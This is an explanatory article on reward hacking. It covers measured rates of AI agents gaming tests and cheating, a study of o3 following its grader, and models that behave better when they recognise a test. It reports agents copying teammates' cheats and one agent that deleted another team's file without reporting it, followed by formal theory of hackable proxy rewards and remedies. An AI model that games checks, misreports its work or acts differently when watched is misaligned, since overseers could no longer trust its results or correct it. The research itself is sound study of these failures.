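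The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. Letting models skip an impossible task had mixed results, as with the agents that could report a faulty test. Explicitly telling models not to use the particular exploit lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales test but fell much less in the coding tests. Ordinary users would probably benefit less, because they would have to know in advance which exploit to forbid.

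### Following the grader

The open models could be compared only before and after training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they wanted to measure "reward-seeking", meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a checking program.

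Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a grader normally rewards what the developer wants, so a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. Telling a model in the prompt that the grader rewards something else is not a good way to tell them apart, because the model may treat the statement as a test.

The researchers therefore made two copies of each saved version and trained them further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then took the same test, and the researchers compared them:

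grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the documents say the grader rewards it − rate when they say the grader rewards the opposite

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, gives the rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
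|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what its documents said about the grader. The team found a similar pattern in a test where a model can falsify reports to a regulator, and a weaker one in coding style choices where neither option is better. The effect was specific to the grader. When the documents described conflicts between the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the gaps changed comparatively little during training.

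These saved versions came from a run that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They are therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning does on its own, and may not describe the o3 that the public used.

Reward-seeking also differs from gaming. A model can have a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without representing the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model behaves well when the grader rewards good behaviour. But the two are related. On one coding feature, an open model that another organisation had trained to exploit its rewards had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

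### Current cheating rates

Some of the newest models game very little, even though they have had the most training in reasoning, so such training doesn't always increase gaming. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which scores each of 20 models by the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

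Two news reports add figures for other models in the same test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude and Grok, and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
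| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Claude Fable 5.2 has both a low rate and high ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the underlying model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

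Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than specification gaming. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan's rates are therefore not comparable with those from the eight settings or with CAISI's, and they are not evidence of a fall from an earlier level.

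Other tests of recent models are less encouraging. All five models in earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took forbidden actions in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

### Why some capable models cheat so little

Better training is one explanation. A developer that finds its model exploiting a task can repair the reward, penalise the exploit or add examples of honest failure. Low rates cluster at two companies, which fits this explanation, but both also make some of the most capable models, so the effect of training is hard to separate from that of ability. Rates also vary widely among Google's three models, which suggests that they don't depend only on which company made the model.

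Training of this kind may work only while an honest solution is feasible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. On the impossible coding tests, by contrast, models cheated more on bugs whose original versions were easy. But no honest solution could pass those tests, so difficulty may have mattered there mainly because agents that understand a bug are better at working around its tests.

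A second explanation is that testers have closed the loopholes. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. Since the models hadn't changed, a low rate on a well-protected test may be due more to the protection than to the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that models wrote explicit reasons for taking the shortcut in 72% of the cheating runs, often treating it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

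Closed loopholes could explain why a model seems to improve between an old test and a new one, but not the differences in Gray Swan's results, because all 20 models faced the same scenarios. A developer can also close loopholes in its training tasks, so that exploits never earn a reward. This improves both the specification and the model that learns from it.

The third explanation is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but a model could still notice that an unfamiliar task looks like a test. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it express less of this awareness. In some cases, the model then became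 more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested themselves, models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. But models can recognise a test without writing so, and most of the commercial models showed little or none of their reasoning.

Reward-seeking makes this explanation more worrying. A model that has learned that graders penalise cheating will do well on a test of cheating, but it may cheat where it detects no grader. The study of o3 also found that models sometimes chose the user's preference over the grader's because they had identified the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, increasingly tracked during training whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. None of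 this proves that the low rates in December 2026 come from recognising tests. Researchers could check by applying the two-copy method to the released models and seeing whether their honesty changes with what the documents say about the grader.

Low rates of gaming can also depend on agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The cheating also carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

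Capability alone doesn't determine whether gaming rises or falls. Ordinary error usually falls because training reduces a measure of that error or of a close substitute. No such measure exists for the gap between the specification and the designer's intention, so a better learner may close the gap, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on which flaws remain and what feedback the learner gets when it finds one.

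## Can an objective that is only roughly right be optimised safely?

Nearly every written objective only approximates what its designer wants, so designers need to know how close the approximation must be before a learner can safely optimise it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that almost no approximation is close enough under a strict notion of safety. Researchers have since proved weaker guarantees, which hold while the learner stays near known behaviour.

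### When two rewards disagree

Write J(π) for the total that policy π earns on average, under either the proxy or the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Unhackable rewards still allow a switch that raises the proxy reward and leaves the true reward unchanged.

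Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 point to the owner, so the true reward is [1,1,1]. The proxy [1,1,0] leaves out the kitchen, and the proxy [1,0,0] rewards only the attic. The robot has eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
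|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1,1,0], which counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, is unhackable. To raise it, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can give up in exchange is the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. The proxy [1,0,0], which counts only the attic, is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises this proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

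A designer might also ignore differences in importance between rooms. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that counts rooms is unhackable, because the two least valuable rooms together are worth more than the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave out details that together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

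### Why random choices remove the safety

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean each room with some probability, and that it starts at 50% for all three (the probabilities are invented). Its true reward is then 1.5 on average, and its reward under [1,1,0] is 1.0. If it raises the attic to 60% and lowers the kitchen to 30%, the proxy reward rises to 1.1 and the true reward falls to 1.4. So this proxy is hackable once the robot can choose at random, even though it was safe for the eight all-or-nothing policies.

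Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with a finite number of states and actions. Consider all policies whose choices depend only on the current state, including those that choose at random. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, at least one of the following is true:

- One of the rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same amount. A constant reward is the obvious case.
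- The two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.

Neither exception helps a designer who has only a rough objective. The learner can't learn anything from a constant reward. An equivalent reward ranks every policy correctly, so it isn't rough. It might be the true reward in different units, or the true reward plus a potential-based bonus.

The proof depends on a policy's visit counts, which record how often it can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these counts:

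J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of [reward for a in s × visit count of a in s]

Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, so for each non-trivial reward it rises fastest in one direction, which is the same everywhere. If the proxy and the true reward share that direction, they rank all policies alike. Otherwise, some step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, as when the robot traded kitchen for attic. If the directions are opposite, every step that raises one lowers the other.

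That step has to end at a policy the learner could adopt. Policies that choose at random fill a solid region in the space of visit counts, so a small enough step from inside the region always ends at another policy. Policies without randomness are isolated points, so the step may not end at any of them, which is why [1,1,0] was safe at first.

Restricting the learner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem covers any set that contains such a solid region. Examples include the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one, however small the distance, and the set of all policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic. Skalse and colleagues found that for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding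 the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The same paper derives the main theorem from a more general result, which also covers a correct reward in a faulty simulator. Suppose the rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most δ. The simulator and reality can then rank two policies in opposite orders, but the gap between the policies cannot exceed δ × H² in both, where H is roughly the number of steps the learner plans ahead. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 when H = 10, and 10 out of 100 when H = 100. The limit rises from 1% to 10% of the total, so the same simulator error can do more damage when the learner plans further ahead.

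### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because a single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no training run would ever move from one policy to the other. The definition also counts cases where the proxy undervalues something excellent. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would give no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values are close, or giving more weight to pairs that training is likely to reach.

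They also stress that hackability doesn't mean a learner will find the bad policy. For example, four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as networks grew. But the theorem does imply that nobody can show a rough objective is safe for every possible learner by examining the objective alone. Any useful guarantee also needs information about which policies the learner will reach.

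### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents known behaviour such as ordinary human driving. To count as a proxy, an objective must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

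The correlation requirement excludes objectives that nobody would have chosen, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, even though optimising them would also make things worse. The comparison with the base policy means that a mediocre result is not hacking if it is still better than what people had before. In the traffic simulator, average speed and short journeys go together when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when a car blocks the ramp, which human drivers rarely do.

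A reward model trained on human judgements usually meets the correlation requirement. It is usually trained on answers that the base policy wrote. If its error is low on fresh answers from that policy, its scores on them must largely rise and fall with the true reward. But that error is an average, so rare answers have very little effect on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model perfectly scores ordinary answers, whose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a million is nonsense with a true reward of −10, but the reward model scores it at +10. Over the base policy's answers, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.9998. A test on 10,000 fresh answers would miss the fault 99% of the time. If a language model trained on these scores produces the nonsense during training, it can learn to write nothing else, which raises its average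 score to 10 and lowers its average true reward to −10.

In terms of the earlier three-part sum, the reward model's generalisation gap is close to zero, but the language model that learns from it has a huge specification gap. The reward model's tiny ordinary error is now part of the language model's objective, so training rewards outputs that exploit it.

### How far a policy can safely move

Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 limits the damage by measuring how far the new policy has moved from the base policy:

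true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The symbol χ² stands for the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. It is 0 if they behave identically. It is 1 if the new policy does only things that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions as before, and about 100 if those things took up about 1%. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does anything the base policy never does.

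Take a proxy with r = 0.9, so that 1 − r² = 0.19. A policy that gains 0.5 on the proxy at a divergence of 1 has a guaranteed true gain:

(0.5 − √0.19) / 0.9 ≈ 0.07

Another policy gains 3 on the proxy but has a divergence of 100:

(3 − √19) / 0.9 ≈ −1.5

The second policy's proxy gain is six times as large, but its true reward may have fallen by up to 1.5 standard deviations. At this correlation, the theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.44 × √χ². With r = 0.99, the threshold drops to 0.14 × √χ².

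The nonsense example shows that the worst case can occur. A language model that writes only the one-in-a-million answer has a divergence of about a million. The formula then gives a lower bound of −10 on the true gain, and the model's true gain is also −10. Even a correlation of 0.9998 offers little protection when a policy diverges this much.

The theorem suggests a penalty. Instead of maximising the proxy alone, training can maximise

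proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where λ is larger when the correlation is weaker. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on the KL divergence, which grows much more slowly. For the model that writes only nonsense, the KL divergence is about 14, compared with a χ² divergence of a million, so a high enough score can outweigh the KL penalty more easily.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that two policies reach, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

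They tested the penalties in several simulated tasks. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. For the language model, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
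|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy, so all four are cases of reward hacking under the new definition. All four improved on their base policies when the χ² penalty was used. In the glucose task, the KL penalty on actions prevented a disaster but produced no improvement, as the insulin example would suggest. For the language model, situations and actions are effectively the same, and the two penalties differed by less than the variation between training runs. The researchers didn't train a language model on the large reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that reward model too.

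These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward to choose that strength wouldn't need a proxy.

A penalty also limits how much the policy can improve, and the size of this effect varies a great deal. In the glucose task, the χ² penalty still allowed 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but in the pandemic task it allowed only 11%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same drawback in the KL penalty, which keeps the reward model accurate but limits how much the policy can learn.

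### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a slightly different bound, in the same units:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

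For the two policies above, it gives 0.073 and −1.46, compared with 0.071 and −1.51 before rounding to one or two figures. The guarantee is only a little stronger, but training now optimises the worst case directly. On traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model tasks, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward.

Part of this advantage comes from training a second network more thoroughly. Both methods use this network to estimate how unusual the policy's behaviour is, but the earlier work trained it too little, so the policy could still visit situations that the base policy never reached. When Liu and colleagues trained the network more thoroughly within the older method, that method's worst-case results also improved.

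Their method still requires a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. In a variant of the method, the designer lists the features that the true reward might depend on, such as journey time and acceleration. The worst-case weights on those features indicate which parts of the proxy are easiest to exploit. The variant loses some of its advantage if the list is wrong.

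### How bad is the result?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that neither definition measures the size of the harm. The cleaning robot's proxy [1,0,0] is hackable, but a robot that maximises it always cleans the attic, so the owner is better off than with no robot. Under the definition that compares a policy with a base policy, one that does barely worse than the base policy counts as hacking just as much as one that does terribly, and even a useful policy can count if the base policy is very good.

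The paper proposes a scale with two fixed points. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. For example, players of the video game Minecraft may have spent years building a city. Baseline value is the value of that city as they keep improving it, and orthogonal value is the value of a world filled with random blocks. A robot that knocks over a vase produces an outcome just below baseline value, while an agent that destroys the city produces one close to orthogonal value.

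The paper calculates both values for a small grid environment, where baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 7 there has done slight harm, and one that scores 1 has undone most of what people had achieved. Both values are hard to calculate outside such examples, so for now the scale is more useful for proving theorems than for testing products.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

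Designers who can't write a good objective can sometimes avoid rewards and train a model to imitate people. For the simulated car, the training data would be recordings of human drivers, and the loss would measure how often the car's action differs from the driver's. Cutting across the forecourt would raise the loss, because the drivers in the recordings waited at the light. Imitation makes the task ordinary supervised learning, with an error rate on a fixed distribution that more data can reduce. That error rate is a less reliable guide to how the car will drive on its own, since one small mistake can take it into situations that no recording covers.

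Imitation is also limited by what people can demonstrate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, contrast objectives that judge actions, as imitation does, with objectives that judge outcomes. A designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but nobody can demonstrate a cure for the agent to imitate. They argue that the main promise of highly capable AI depends on outcome objectives, which also leave room for extreme strategies. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed outcome objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

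Human feedback can improve a faulty proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a designer's written reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward, and a person then judges whether a run by that policy is better than a run by a reference policy. When the judgement contradicts the written reward, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one. This is usually the right correction, because most known exploits involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour.

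The method matched or beat every alternative in four tasks, including traffic and glucose, and generally needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It did so even when the reference policy was an untrained network. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, and real people might give noisier answers. In the glucose task, optimising the repaired reward for much longer made the results worse again.

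Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that, once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, and the repaired and true rewards are unhackable. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about random policies, because it covers only the trained and reference policies. The proof also assumes a complete set of error-free comparisons.

Designers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, because an exploit that works on one may not work on the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why this helps. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, however, a combination of reward models improved only slightly on the original policy.

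A reward may work well where the designer tested it and fail somewhere new. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address this by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. The robot reasons backwards with a formula for how likely Alice was to write each possible reward:

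probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the test environment)

The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since her test environment contained no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. Her choice of reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about the value of crossing lava. As an invented example, suppose the robot considers values of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and crossing would save 2 points of travel time. In the worst case, crossing is worth −8, so a cautious robot goes around the lava.

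In another version, two sensors that always agreed during Alice's tests disagree about some squares, with one indicating grass and the other the target. A robot that takes the reward literally goes to those squares, while the cautious robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree. The same caution would make the cautious robot avoid harmless new terrain, so it may need to ask for help.

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the environment it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list this among the restrictive assumptions of earlier work, and it does not hold for many of the best-known exploits. If OpenAI's researchers had chosen the CoastRunners score specifically for that game, the method would treat the boat's circling as evidence that they wanted it to circle.

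Keeping a learner near a base policy requires less knowledge of what is wrong with the objective. It limits how much the learner can exploit any flaw in the objective, provided the base policy rarely does so already, but it doesn't correct the flaw. It suits tasks where known behaviour is acceptable and modest improvements are enough. For learned rewards, Skalse and colleagues also recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before releasing it.

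More data of the same kind doesn't fix a wrong objective. In the nonsense example, a million more answers from the base policy would contain about one instance of the fault. Once the language model has begun to exploit the fault, a few dozen of its current answers would contain many instances. But as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp, judging these answers helps only if the judges recognise the fault.
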